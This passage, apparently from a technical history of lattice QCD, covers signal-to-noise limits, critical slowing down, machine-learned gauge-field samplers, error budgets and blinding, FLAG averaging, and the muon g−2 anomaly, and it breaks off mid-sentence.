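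Existing estimates cover much smaller problems. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (2026) considers gluons without quarks in two dimensions of space. Simulating how they change over time on a 3 × 3 grid is already at the limit of the best conventional supercomputers. A quantum computer could handle a 10 × 10 grid with about 100 error-corrected qubits and 3.2 million T gates, a type of operation that takes a lot of computing resources to protect from errors. This estimate drastically simplifies the gluon field by representing it with one qubit per grid point.

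In three dimensions the numbers are much larger. *Block Encoding Non-Abelian Lattice Gauge Theory* (2026) describes earlier estimates for the gluons of QCD as "prohibitively enormous" and reduces the number of T gates needed for the main operation, which acts on one of the grid's smallest squares, to 10⁵ or 10⁶. A grid of 10³ points has 3,000 such squares, so acting once on each would take 300 million to 3 billion T gates. Simulating a process over time requires repeating this many times, and the count does not include quarks.

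### Why a nucleon's signal disappears

An exponential cost also appears in ordinary simulations at zero density, where every weight is positive. A nucleon's correlator falls as exp(−m_N t), where m_N is its mass and t the time it travels. The statistical noise depends on the average of the correlator's squared magnitude, which describes three quarks and three antiquarks travelling together. The lightest particles they can form are three pions, so the squared noise falls as exp(−3m_π t) and the noise itself as exp(−1.5m_π t). For N samples,

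signal ÷ noise ∝ √N × exp(−(m_N − 1.5m_π)t).

With a nucleon mass of 939 MeV and a pion mass of 138 MeV, the difference in the exponent is 732 MeV, or 3.7 per femtometre. The number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy grows as the square of this exponential, so following the nucleon for one more femtometre takes about 1,700 times as many samples. If computing power grows tenfold every five years, an increase of that size takes 16 years. For a single pion the signal and the noise fall at the same rate, which is one reason pion properties are among the most precise lattice results.

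For the axial charge, a number that governs how fast neutrons decay, *Multi-boson block factorization of fermions* (2017) reports that the operators involved should, in theory, be about 2.5 fm apart. Calculations at the time were limited to 1.0 to 1.5 fm. Physicists therefore use shorter time separations, where heavier states still contaminate the signal, and fit a model to remove the contamination. This replaces a statistical error with a systematic one that depends on the model.

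Nuclei are much harder. *High Statistics Analysis using Anisotropic Clover Lattices* (2009) gives the corresponding law for A nucleons, in which the exponent is A times as large. For helium-4, one more femtometre would take 1,700⁴, or about 8 trillion, times as many samples. The number of ways to connect the quarks also grows roughly as the factorial of their number.

Wagman and Savage (2016), in *On the Statistics of Baryon Correlation Functions in Lattice QCD*, showed that this noise results from a sign problem. The nucleon's correlator on each configuration is a complex number, and at late times its phases nearly cancel in the average. They devised an analysis in which the noise stays constant relative to the signal as t grows. The method introduces a new systematic error, and the exponential noise returns in the extrapolation needed to remove it. The method still gave accurate nucleon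 masses from late times that standard methods could not use.

Shifting the path of integration can reduce this kind of noise too. It changes only the observable, so the program can use ordinary configurations. So far physicists have tested this mainly in simpler two- and three-dimensional theories. *Machine learning for lattice QCD* (Kanwar, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the machine-learning techniques that had not become standard in large calculations by late 2025.

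### Multilevel sampling

Multilevel methods reduce the exponent by sampling different parts of the grid separately. The program divides the grid into two regions in time, holds the links between them fixed, and generates n versions of each region. Any version of one region can be combined with any version of the other, so 2n regional updates provide n² combinations. In the ideal case, the error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Following a nucleon for another femtometre would then take about 40 times as many samples, instead of 1,700 times as many.

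This works well for gluons, whose action couples only neighbouring links. *Exponential Error Reduction for Glueball Calculations Using a Two-Level Algorithm* (2024) applies it to glueballs, particles made entirely of gluons, in a theory without quarks. The program still has to repeat the procedure for many settings of the fixed links, and the fluctuations between those settings limit the gain.

Quarks make it harder to divide the lattice into regions, because their determinant depends on every link and their propagators cross from one region to another. *Domain decomposition, multi-level integration and exponential noise reduction in lattice QCD* (2016) splits most of the result into regional pieces, because propagators shrink with distance, and leaves only a small correction to connect them. The 2017 work on block factorization splits the determinant in a similar way, using auxiliary fields.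 *Statistical Angles on the Lattice QCD Signal-to-Noise Problem* (2017) reports successful use of multilevel sampling for gluons, but only early tests for baryons.

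## Slow sampling on fine lattices and neural-network samplers, 2010–2026

Multilevel methods get more information out of each configuration, but a lattice result also needs enough configurations that differ from one another. Successive configurations in a Hybrid Monte Carlo (HMC) chain resemble each other more on finer grids, and by 2010 this had become a serious obstacle to taking the continuum limit. Since 2019 physicists have tried to avoid the chain by training neural networks to turn random noise into gluon fields.

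### Counting independent configurations

Suppose that a chain gives N successive values of some quantity O. The autocorrelation ρ(t) measures how much a value still resembles the one t steps earlier. It equals 1 at t = 0 and falls towards zero as the chain forgets its past. Adding it up gives the integrated autocorrelation time,

τ_int = ½ + ρ(1) + ρ(2) + …,

and the statistical error of the average is

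error = σ × √(2τ_int/N),

where σ is the spread of the individual values. N configurations are therefore worth only N/(2τ_int) independent ones. If τ_int is 50, then 10,000 configurations count as 100, and the error is ten times as large as it would be for independent samples.

Physicists have to estimate τ_int from the chain itself. In *Critical slowing down and error analysis in lattice QCD simulations* (2010), Schaefer, Sommer and Virotta warned that a chain cannot reveal autocorrelations much longer than its own length. If a quantity has hardly moved during a run, its average can be wrong and still have a small error bar.

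### Why finer grids slow the chain

HMC draws new random momenta at the start of each path, so over many paths the configuration follows a random walk. On a finer grid, a pattern the size of a hadron spans more points, so changing it takes more small moves. A random walk takes about n² steps to cover a distance of n steps, which suggests that autocorrelation times grow as 1/a². Physicists call this critical slowing down, because simulations in statistical mechanics slow down in the same way near a critical point, where distant parts of a material fluctuate together.

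The topological charge Q can slow down much more. It is a whole number that counts how often the gluon field twists around itself across the box. In continuous space, no smooth change to the field can alter Q, just as a closed loop of string wound around a pole keeps its number of turns unless someone cuts it. The fields therefore fall into separate sectors, one for each value of Q. On a coarse grid, a field can move between sectors by passing through configurations with a high action. These configurations become extremely improbable as the spacing shrinks, and a chain may then stay in one sector for its entire length. This problem, called topological freezing, can bias other results because the true average covers all sectors.

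### What happens when the spacing is halved

In *Investigating the critical slowing down of QCD simulations* (2009), Schaefer, Sommer and Virotta reported that in runs with two kinds of sea quark, the autocorrelation time of the charge rose sharply below a spacing of about 0.08 fm. They then measured the effect in the theory of gluons alone, where they could run very long chains. The table gives autocorrelation times in units of HMC's fictitious time, for boxes 2.2 fm across. The last column is for the average over the grid's smallest squares, calculated on smoothed links.

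| Lattice spacing | Grid | τ_int, squared charge | τ_int, smallest squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.140 fm | 16⁴ | 5.9 ± 0.5 | 30 ± 5 |
| 0.093 fm | 24⁴ | 43 ± 9 | 46 ± 10 |
| 0.070 fm | 32⁴ | 178 ± 54 | 42 ± 7 |
| 0.047 fm | 48⁴ | 2,453 ± 959 | 55 ± 5 |

Schaefer and colleagues found that the autocorrelation time of the squared topological charge grew roughly as 1/a⁵, where a is the lattice spacing, although an exponential fitted the data equally well. For products of links around squares 0.5 fm wide, the autocorrelation time grew only as about 1/a^0.6.

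Halving the spacing from 0.093 to 0.047 fm multiplied the autocorrelation time of the squared charge by 57, with an uncertainty of more than 40 per cent. The finer grid also has 16 times as many points, so one independent value took roughly 900 times as much work, before allowing for shorter integration steps. An independent value for the smallest squares took about 19 times as much. The finest run lasted about 700,000 time units but produced only about 76 independent values of the squared charge, while a run less than a tenth as long at 0.093 fm produced about 400. The formulas for computing work from 2001 to 2008 had given a factor of 16 to 128 for halving the spacing. The later formulas used the smallest squares as the test of independence, which this slowdown hardly affects.

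Slow changes in the charge also affect other quantities. For the mass of a meson made of charm quarks, the autocorrelation fell to 0.2 within six time units, but a faint tail was visible for about 200 units. The tail contributed around half of τ_int, so an analysis that cut it off would have underestimated the error by about 30 per cent. Schaefer and colleagues proposed estimating the longest autocorrelation time from the slowest quantity available and adding a corresponding tail to all the others. *Topological susceptibility and the sampling of field space in N_f=2 lattice QCD* (2014) used this method for simulations with two kinds of sea quark.

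Tuning HMC helps only up to a point. At a lattice spacing of 0.093 fm, lengthening each path from 0.5 to 4 time units cut the autocorrelation time of the squared charge from 128 to 33, but doubling the length again brought no further gain. The autocorrelation time also depends on the gluon action. At a spacing of about 0.09 fm, it was 34 with Wilson's action and 220 with an improved one.

### Open boundaries and very large grids

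Lattice programs normally join the last time slice of the grid to the first, so the field has no edges. In *Lattice QCD without topology barriers* (2011), Lüscher and Schaefer proposed leaving the two ends open. Charge can then flow in and out through the ends and no longer has to be a whole number, so the separate sectors disappear. In their simulations of gluons alone, autocorrelation times grew approximately as 1/a². At that rate, halving the spacing multiplies them by 4 instead of 57.

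*Status and challenges of simulations with dynamical fermions* (2012) explains that open ends leave particle masses unchanged, because the fields still evolve from one time slice to the next by the same rule. The spatial directions still wrap around, so particles can have definite momenta. But the open ends distort the physics nearby, so physicists have to measure well away from them.

Open boundaries may also help least in the interior of the grid, where physicists most need the improvement. *Scaling, topological tunneling and actions for weak coupling DWF calculations* (2013) compared open and periodic grids in otherwise identical runs. Autocorrelation times were much shorter near the open boundaries than in the interior, where the history of the topological charge looked no better than on periodic grids. Even so, the European CLS collaboration used open boundaries for a major set of configurations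 with sea quarks. Söldner (2015), in *Lattice QCD with 2+1 Flavors and Open Boundaries*, cites the long autocorrelations at lattice spacings below about 0.05 fm as the reason.

Lüscher later suggested another approach, simulating one or a few enormous grids instead of many ordinary ones. Distant regions fluctuate almost independently, so an average over regions can replace an average over configurations. The total charge may stay frozen, but it has little influence on any small region. Measurements by Schaefer and colleagues support this. The slowest mode accounted for about 70 per cent of the fluctuations of the squared charge in half of their grid, but only 15 per cent in a sixteenth of it.

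The disadvantages are that such a grid needs a lot of memory and that the computing time spent before the chain reaches equilibrium yields no usable data. HMC's acceptance test also needs more precise arithmetic on larger grids.

### Turning noise into gluon fields

A learned sampler draws each new configuration from fresh noise, so its proposals have no autocorrelation. The earliest kind to attract wide interest in lattice physics was the normalizing flow, a neural network that computes a reversible function f. It takes a set of random links z with a known probability density r(z) and turns it into a gluon field U = f(z). Because f is reversible, the program can calculate the probability density of its own output:

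q(U) = r(z) ÷ |det ∂f/∂z|.

Training adjusts the network until q is close to the target distribution p(U), which is proportional to exp(−S[U]). This requires only the action, not a stock of existing configurations. To correct the remaining mismatch, the program accepts a proposal U′ in place of the current configuration U with probability

min(1, p(U′)q(U) ÷ p(U)q(U′)).

The accept/reject step would accept every proposal from a perfect network, but it rejects most proposals from a poor one, so the chain keeps repeating old configurations and autocorrelation returns. The results are still correct if the chain is long enough and the network can produce every kind of field.

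Albergo, Kanwar and Shanahan tested flows in 2019 on a two-dimensional theory with a single number at each grid point. Later work moved to two-dimensional gauge theories in 2020, then to theories with quark-like particles, and then to four-dimensional QCD (Ranner, Aarts and colleagues, *Sampling non-abelian lattice gauge theories with diffusion models*, 2026). The QCD test used a small, coarse grid.

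Flows have trouble with large grids because the effects of small errors in different regions multiply. Suppose a flow's mismatch with the target halves the effective number of samples on one grid. Doubling all four sides gives 16 regions of that size. If they are independent, the effective fraction falls to 0.5¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000. A better network would reduce the mismatch in each region, but the effective fraction would still fall exponentially with volume.

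### Diffusion models in two dimensions

Diffusion models, widely used to generate images, learn to remove noise gradually. *Generalizable Equivariant Diffusion Models for Non-Abelian Lattice Gauge Theory* (Aarts, Habibi and colleagues, Physical Review Letters, November 2026) tested them on two theories in two dimensions whose links hold 2 × 2 matrices. Both theories are non-Abelian, meaning that the order of multiplying the matrices matters, as it does in QCD. Alharazin, Panteleeva and Sun (2026) developed a separate model for one of these theories in *Diffusion Models for SU(2) Lattice Gauge Theory in Two Dimensions*.

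The method has four steps:

1. Take configurations from HMC and multiply each link by a random matrix, with increasing amounts of noise, until nothing of the original remains.
2. Train a network to estimate the score at every noise level. The score is the direction in which a noisy field becomes more probable fastest.
3. Start from pure noise. Move the links a little way along the score, add some fresh randomness, and repeat this 250 times. Then go to the next lower noise level, and continue through all 800 levels.
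4. In the last 2 per cent of the levels, accept or reject each move using the true action.

With no noise, the score is minus the gradient of the action, which physicists know exactly. The network is needed for intermediate noise levels. The action is proportional to β, a parameter that increases as the grid gets finer, so multiplying the score by β/β₀ lets a network trained at β₀ generate configurations for a finer grid.

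Aarts, Habibi and colleagues trained ten networks, each with 15,266 adjustable parameters, on 100,000 HMC configurations of a 16 × 16 lattice at β = 2. They do not report the training time. Generating 10,000 configurations took about 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, or about 7 seconds per configuration of 512 links.

Exact answers are available in two dimensions, and the model matched them up to a β of about 14, on grids of up to 64 × 64 points. At β = 18 it failed for one of the theories. The average squared charge per grid point came out as 0.00837 ± 0.00005, which is 31 per cent above the exact value of 0.00640 and far outside the stated error. The accept–reject step guarantees the right distribution only after enough moves, and this run made too few to sample the charge correctly. Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics*, say that learned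 samplers should report autocorrelation times, coverage of the topological sectors, and acceptance rates or reweighting corrections. In this case an acceptance rate alone would not have revealed the size of the error.

The group's longer companion paper, *Analytical Foundations and Numerical Scaling Tests* (2026), found that more moves at each noise level corrected the charge, but that finer grids needed more moves. The slowdown on fine grids had therefore returned, this time within the generation of each configuration.

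At β = 2, the acceptance rate fell only slightly on larger grids, and it fell substantially only when β and the grid were both large. The group judged this decline to be slower than exponential, and so better than that of flows. But the two acceptance rates measure different things, because a flow proposes a whole configuration at once, while the diffusion model proposes one small move. The companion paper cautions that its acceptance rate does not translate directly into a number of useful samples.

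Some of the benefit also came from approaching the target gradually, which does not require a network. The companion paper compared the diffusion model with two versions of ordinary Langevin dynamics, one that kept β at 18 throughout and one that raised it steadily from zero to 18. Raising β gradually gave much better results for the charge than keeping it fixed, though the diffusion model converged sooner than either version. With enough steps, all three gave the right answer. Larger networks did not help, since models with 1,322 and 104,386 parameters had similar acceptance rates.

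### Learned samplers against HMC in four dimensions

No learned sampler appears to have clearly beaten HMC in four dimensions using the same total amount of computation, including training. Komijani, Marinkovic and Turgut (2026), in *Diffusion model for SU(N) gauge theories*, directly compared a diffusion model with HMC for the gluons of QCD, without quarks, on a grid of just 4⁴ points. They counted how often each method added up the products of links next to a given link, a step both repeat. The table gives the work for one configuration as a number of HMC paths.

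| | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | about 5 | about 511 |
| HMC, starting from random links | about 10 (assumed) | 60 |

The diffusion model needed half as much work as HMC at β = 3, where the lattice spacing is too coarse to be useful. At β = 6, where the spacing is about 0.09 fm, it needed more than eight times as much. Small errors in the learned score built up as the program removed the noise, so the program had to take 20 steps and make corrections between them. The comparison also favours the model. It leaves out the computing for training and for the 4,096 HMC configurations used as training data. The model skips the accept–reject step, so its samples are biased. The comparison also restarts HMC from random links for every configuration, whereas a real chain does so only once.

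In November 2026 Ranner and colleagues extended their two-dimensional method to a 4⁴ grid at β = 5, where it reproduced the averages around small loops. They did not compare how much computation it needed with what HMC needs, and said it was unclear how well it would perform on realistic lattice QCD.

A grid of 32³ × 64 points, already realistic in 2003, has about 8,000 times as many points as the grids in these tests. Realistic calculations also include sea quarks, which diffusion models have so far handled only in simple theories such as two-dimensional electromagnetism. HMC also cannot supply a reliable set of training configurations at spacings where the charge is frozen. Training on a coarse grid and rescaling the score would avoid this problem, but physicists have demonstrated it only in two dimensions.

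Hybrids of networks and conventional sampling may reach that goal sooner. Stochastic flows insert ordinary Monte Carlo updates between a series of network transformations, so each transformation has to change the distribution only slightly. The companion paper reports that they scale to larger grids much better than plain flows do, and physicists have already applied them to four-dimensional gluon fields. Another hybrid keeps HMC but uses a network to change the variables in which it runs. *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* reports that this significantly reduced autocorrelation in a two-dimensional version of electromagnetism.

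Networks can also reduce the need for fine grids. Physicists have trained them to represent a fixed-point action, which is designed to have very small errors from the lattice spacing, and this has worked well for gluons in four dimensions. The action takes a lot of computing to evaluate, which makes HMC slow. Aarts, Habibi and colleagues suggest running HMC with this action once to produce a training set, then generating further configurations with a diffusion model. Coarser grids would be accurate enough, so the model would not have to work on very large grids.

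## Error budgets, blinding and published averages, 2010–2026

Faster machines and better algorithms reduce statistical errors, but a systematic error can go unmeasured, as the error from quenching did for almost two decades. Groups now publish an itemized budget of their errors, and many hide the answer from themselves until they have finished the analysis. A standing committee, the Flavour Lattice Averaging Group (FLAG), decides which results are good enough to average.

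### One error budget, line by line

Alexandrou, Bacchio and colleagues (2026), in *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment*, calculated hadronic vacuum polarization (HVP), the effect of virtual quarks on a photon. HVP is the main source of uncertainty in the muon's predicted magnetism. The calculation sums a correlator over time, and the group also analysed short, intermediate and long times separately. The table covers the largest component, which comes from the up and down quarks, at intermediate times. The result is (186.58 ± 0.52) × 10⁻¹⁰.

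| Source of error | Uncertainty | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 0.27 | Scatter between configurations |
| Lattice spacing | 0.19 | Spread between continuum extrapolations |
| Box size | 0.40 | Gap between a simulation and a model |
| Total | 0.52 | Square root of the sum of squares |

Unlimited sampling on the same grids would remove only the first line and reduce the total from 0.52 to 0.44.

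To take the continuum limit, the group used four lattice spacings from 0.079 to 0.049 fm. It computed two versions of the correlator at each spacing and fitted the eight points with curves that had to meet at zero spacing.

Alexandrou and colleagues extrapolated to the continuum for a box 5.46 fm wide and then corrected for its finite size. At the coarsest spacing, they also simulated a box 7.6 fm wide, which gave a result 1.15 higher. A model of pion pairs predicted a difference of 0.75. The simulated difference was probably too large because of a grid effect on the pion mass. The model left out heavier states, so its prediction was probably too small. They adopted 1.15 as the correction and judged its error to be 0.40, the gap between the two estimates. This was the largest error in their budget.

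The error budget has no separate entry for the quark masses. The simulations used masses close to their physical values, and the group calculated how the result responds to small changes in each mass and corrected for the remaining difference. For the strange and charm sea quarks, this response was too noisy to measure on the large grids, so the group generated several thousand extra configurations in small boxes. Such corrections took up an important part of the project's computing.

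To set the scale, the group fixed the pion's decay constant at 130.5 MeV. A second convention instead fixes a length derived from the gluon field, which corresponds to a decay constant of 131.00 ± 0.27 MeV. The result falls by 0.65 for each MeV added to the decay constant, so using the second convention lowers the result by about 0.3 and raises its total error to 0.55.

These simulations give the up and down quarks equal masses and leave out electromagnetism. Alexandrou and colleagues took the correction for both simplifications from earlier work. At intermediate times the correction adds about 0.4 and hardly changes the error. Over all times it is close to zero, but its uncertainty is 3.4, compared with 7.4 from all other sources.

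### Weighting alternative analyses

In 2008 the BMW group took the spread of its alternative analyses as the systematic error. Many groups now also weight the alternatives by how well they fit. For fits to the same data, the usual weight is

weight ∝ exp(−χ²/2 − k),

where χ² measures how far the curve misses the points, relative to their errors, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter has to reduce χ² by more than 2 to earn a curve more weight. The weighted average gives the result, and the spread of the fits contributes to the systematic error.

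The weights rank only the fits that someone chose to include. Three teams within Alexandrou's collaboration analysed the data separately and made different choices, but their results agreed well. One team also tried leaving out coarse grids, and another kept only fits in which every coefficient for the grid error differed from zero by at least one standard error. The collaboration decided against this last rule because it lets random fluctuations select the fits and can exclude reasonable ones.

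The spread among variants does not account for an effect that all of them omit. The collaboration's earlier result for short times did not include a correction for the slight mistuning of one mass parameter. Adding this correction and a finer grid lowered the light-quark value by 0.27, or about one standard error. The three teams also used the same lattice spacings and mass corrections, so a mistake in either would have affected all of them.

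### Hiding the answer

Physicists who know the expected answer may stop looking for mistakes once they reach it. Jansen recommended blind analysis to lattice groups in 2008. The simplest method is to multiply the data by a secret number. *B- and D-meson semileptonic decays with highly improved staggered quarks* (2021) describes a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, which the group planned to remove only after completing its analysis of systematic errors. In *Hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (2024), the factor for the light quarks could be from 0.64 to 1.44. The software applied it without altering the stored data, so it could not accidentally remain there after unblinding.

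A single factor fails if the analysts already know some of the data, since they can divide to find it. The RBC and UKQCD collaborations faced this problem in *An update of Euclidean windows of the hadronic vacuum polarization* (2023), because they had already shared results from their two coarser grids. They replaced the true correlator C₀ with

C(t) = (b₀ + b₁a² + b₂a⁴) × C₀(t),

with secret values of b₀, b₁ and b₂ for each of five analysis teams. Two known grids cannot determine three unknown numbers.

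Alexandrou and colleagues added 14 to 18 fictitious states to each team's correlator, with random energies between 0.75 and 2 GeV. In *The hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 at long distances* (2024), one physicist altered the function that weights the correlator at different times. The analysts received five altered versions and had to find a single procedure that worked for all of them.

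Unblinding usually takes two steps. Teams first finish their analyses separately and compare results under a common blinding, which shows whether they agree without revealing the answer. They then settle on one procedure and freeze it before removing the blinding. *The long-distance window of the hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2* (2024) describes comparisons between pairs of teams, followed by a joint unblinding on 19 July 2024. Alexandrou's three teams compared results on 28 April 2026, and the blinding shift they later removed was about six times the final error.

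Blinding prevents analysts from steering towards a known value, but it does not reveal a mistake they all make. For *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (2024), a script removed the blinding and inserted the results into the manuscript without human intervention. Referees still raised several concerns, including a possible unnoticed excited state in the calculation of the Ω mass, which is often used to set the lattice spacing. After they had seen the answer, the physicists responded to the concerns by adding uncertainties to the contribution from long times.

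### How FLAG rates results

Physicists outside the field often want a single best value for a quantity. FLAG formed in 2007 to provide such values and published its first review in 2010. By the second edition, it had 28 members from the major lattice groups, according to *Lattice inputs to Flavor Physics* (2015). Steven Gottlieb, whose low estimate of the computing required had surprised the Berlin audience in 2001, is now one of the editors.

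*FLAG Review 2024* (Aoki, Blum and colleagues, 2024) rates each calculation on every source of error with a green star, a green circle or a red square. The table lists the main standards. Its box sizes are calculated using the general formula with a pion of natural mass.

| Source of error | Green star | Green circle |
|---|---|---|
| Quark mass | Three pion masses, the lightest below 200 MeV; or two, one within 10 MeV of 135 MeV and the other below 200 MeV | Three pion masses, the lightest at 200–400 MeV; or two, the lightest below 200 MeV; or one within 10 MeV of 135 MeV |
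| Lattice spacing | Three spacings, two of them below 0.1 fm, the largest at least 1.41 times the smallest | Two spacings, one of them below 0.1 fm, the largest at least 1.18 times the smallest |
| Box size | About 4.7 fm, or three sizes | About 3.2 fm, or two sizes |
| Conversion to standard conventions | Calculated without perturbation theory | Perturbation theory with a reasonable error estimate |

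A calculation that meets neither standard gets a red square, and a single red square excludes it from the average. The 2009 PACS-CS calculation would get a red square under these rules because it used only one lattice spacing. FLAG tightens the standards as the field improves. The second edition also required three spacings for a star, but the 2015 summary of its rules includes no minimum ratio between them.

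The ratings cover the simulation's parameters, not the quality of the analysis. FLAG can also leave out a result with no red squares, for example if its error budget omits an important source of error. Members of each working group come from different collaborations and generally do not rate their own papers. The standard ratings do not cover topological freezing. According to Aoki and colleagues, few of the results they reviewed used methods designed to avoid it, and physicists usually assume that the resulting errors are under control.

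### From ratings to an average

FLAG weights each accepted result by the inverse square of its error. Different groups often analyse the same configurations, and FLAG then treats their statistical errors as fully correlated. Averaging two results with errors of 1 per cent reduces the error to 0.7 per cent if the errors are independent, but leaves it at 1 per cent if they are fully correlated. If the results differ by more than expected from their errors, FLAG enlarges the error of the average.

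For the ratio of the kaon's decay constant to the pion's, the average for simulations with charm sea quarks is 1.1934 ± 0.0019. It rests on five papers, one each from the HPQCD, Fermilab–MILC and CalLat collaborations and two from ETMC. The first three used configurations from the same MILC family, so the average contains less independent information than five independent results would. The average of seven other papers, whose simulations had no charm sea quarks, is 1.1916 ± 0.0034. In 2009 the most precise result in Onogi's collection had an error of 0.007.

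The 2024 edition of the FLAG review covers papers up to the end of April 2024. It adds a section on separating the effects of the strong force from those of electromagnetism and the mass difference between up and down quarks. Only the combined result is unambiguous, so groups need a common convention to compare their partial results. FLAG recommends the first convention in the HVP budget. The 2024 edition also drops the section on the constants of chiral perturbation theory, where progress had slowed.

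### The scattered decay constants

Jansen considered several possible causes of the scatter he found in pion decay constants in 2008: the conversion factor that some formulations require, the length used to set the scale, small boxes and coarse grids. Results from formulations that need no conversion factor agreed better, but he did not think this proved that the factor was the cause, because others had calculated it precisely. The proton masses did agree, but they had larger errors, so grid effects too small to see in them could still show up in the decay constants. In one test with a spacing of 0.09 fm, two quark formulations on the same configurations gave the same pion mass but decay constants 19 per cent apart.

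Comparing formulations exposed this problem. FLAG's 2024 average for the pion's decay constant is 130.2 ± 0.8 MeV, from four papers, and its two averages for the kaon's are both 155.7 MeV. Finer grids, larger boxes and lighter quarks each address several of the causes Jansen suspected, so we can't tell from the later agreement what caused the problem. All three mainly require computer time, so more computing probably resolved much of the disagreement once the comparison had revealed it.

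### The axial charge of the nucleon

Measurements of neutron decay put the nucleon's axial charge at about 1.275. For years lattice results were too low, often by around 10 per cent. To calculate the charge, a program creates a nucleon, lets it interact with a current halfway through, and removes it after a time T. Heavier states contaminate the result by an amount proportional to exp(−ΔE × T/2), where ΔE is their extra energy, roughly twice the pion mass. At the physical pion mass, this factor is 0.50 for T = 1 fm and still 0.17 for T = 2.5 fm, the separation recommended on theoretical grounds. Going from 1 to 2.5 fm would take about 70,000 times as many samples, because noise quickly overwhelms the nucleon signal as T increases.

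Experiment showed that the lattice results were wrong but not why. Small boxes were another possible cause, and Jansen cited runs in which they changed the axial charge by 15–20 per cent. More computing could provide larger boxes, but more samples at the same T would have reduced only the statistical error, not the bias from excited states. Groups had to model these states and subtract their contribution. FLAG now rates how well nucleon calculations control them. Its averages for the axial charge are 1.263 ± 0.010 with charm sea quarks and 1.265 ± 0.020 without, both compatible with experiment. Physicists knew the experimental value while they developed the fits, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

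### Do two nucleons bind?

In nature a proton and a neutron bind to form a deuteron, but two neutrons do not bind. Many early lattice calculations with quarks heavier than those in nature found that both pairs were deeply bound. The HAL QCD collaboration, which calculates a potential between the nucleons, found that neither pair was bound. No experiment could settle the question, because nobody can change the quark masses in a laboratory. Bulava, Clark and colleagues recall in *Di-nucleons do not form bound states at heavy pion mass* (2025) that physicists at first attributed the disagreement to uncontrolled errors in HAL QCD's method.

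The force between the nucleons changes the pair's total energy by only about 0.1 per cent. The next state is typically 20–50 MeV higher, so the lowest state dominates a simple correlator only after 4–10 fm, but noise swamps the signal at around 2 fm. If a program uses the same operator at both ends, every exponential in the correlator has a positive coefficient, and the apparent energy falls steadily towards the true one. The early calculations instead created six quarks at one point and removed two nucleons with definite momenta, so some coefficients could be negative and the apparent energy could settle at a wrong value.

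Bulava and colleagues built an example that follows the early data. With their coefficients and the early calculations' lattice spacing of 0.145 fm, the apparent energy stays 21 to 23 MeV too low from the 10th to the 20th time step. They offer it only as an illustration of how the mistake could have happened.

They then ran the competing methods on the same 1,490 configurations, with a pion mass of 714 MeV. Their main method used up to 21 operators at once, with the same set at both ends. It ruled out a bound deuteron by more than five standard errors and a bound pair of neutrons by about two and a half. Adding the six-quark operator produced one extra state at high energy and left the low energies unchanged. HAL QCD's method also found no bound states, although its numbers differed slightly for reasons the group could not determine. The calculation used only one lattice spacing, so it does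 not give a continuum limit.

*Interaction between two hadrons in lattice QCD* (2025), written from HAL QCD's side of the dispute, says there is a consensus that these bound states do not exist, at least at the lattice spacings studied. It adds that earlier claims of bound states of three or more baryons are very likely false too, which undermines the studies of nuclei based on them.

More samples would have made the false energy look more convincing. At the masses Bulava and colleagues used, following the pair from 2 to 4 fm in Euclidean time would take about 4 billion times as many samples. Blinding would not have helped, since every analyst would have read the same wrong energy from the correlator. The disagreement with HAL QCD exposed the problem, and running the rival methods on shared configurations ruled out other explanations.

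*Two-nucleon systems at mπ≈292 MeV from lattice QCD* (2026) found that both nucleon pairs are also unbound at a much lower pion mass. Bulava and colleagues want calculations at pion masses below about 200 MeV before anyone extrapolates to the physical point, where the deuteron is bound.

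## The muon's magnetic moment, calculation against data, 2017–2026

Unlike the dispute over pairs of nucleons, lattice calculations of hadronic vacuum polarization (HVP) could be checked against an experimental value, and they contradicted it. Physicists used to take HVP from measured collisions between electrons and positrons when they predicted the muon's magnetic moment. That prediction missed the measured moment by enough to suggest undiscovered particles. In 2020 the BMW collaboration calculated a larger HVP, which removed more than half of the discrepancy. In 2025 the physicists who maintain the standard prediction replaced the collision data with lattice results.

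### The anomaly

The muon is a short-lived particle similar to the electron but 207 times as heavy. It acts as a small magnet, with a magnetic moment

μ = g × (q/2m) × S,

where q is its charge, m its mass and S its spin. The number g would be exactly 2 if the muon did not interact with the virtual particles around it. The anomalous magnetic moment, or anomaly, is a_μ = (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.00117. Every kind of particle that interacts with the muon contributes to it, including any that physicists have not discovered. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2026), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, explain that the contribution of a new heavy particle usually grows with the square of the electron's or muon's own mass. This makes the muon's anomaly about 43,000 times as sensitive as the electron's.

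To measure the anomaly, physicists store muons in a ring with a magnetic field B. Each muon's spin turns slightly faster than its direction of travel, and the difference between the two frequencies is

ω = a_μ × qB/m.

When a muon decays, the most energetic positrons travel mostly in the direction of its spin, so the number reaching the detectors rises and falls at this frequency. Brookhaven measured the anomaly to 540 parts per billion. Fermilab reused Brookhaven's ring and reached 460 parts per billion in 2021, 200 in 2023 and 127 in June 2025, from more than 300 billion positrons. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) gives a full account. The two laboratories' results agree and average 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 in units of 10⁻¹¹, a precision of 124 parts per billion. Values below are in the same units.

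The Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group, publishes agreed predictions in reports called White Papers. The table gives the prediction from the second White Paper, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025). The Standard Model is the established theory of particles and forces.

| Contribution | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
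| Electromagnetism | 116,584,718.8 | 0.2 |
| Weak force | 154.4 | 0.4 |
| HVP, leading term | 7,132 | 61 |
| HVP, higher-order terms | −87.2 | 1.3 |
| Hadrons coupled to four photons | 115.5 | 9.9 |
| Total | 116,592,033 | 62 |

The muon emits and reabsorbs photons, and hadronic vacuum polarization (HVP) arises when one of them briefly turns into quarks and gluons. The leading HVP term makes up only 0.006 per cent of the anomaly, but it causes nearly all of the error in the calculated value.

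### Two ways to calculate HVP

An electron and a positron can annihilate into a photon, which then turns into hadrons. How often this happens depends on the same coupling between photons and hadrons that produces HVP, so physicists can calculate the leading term from measured rates:

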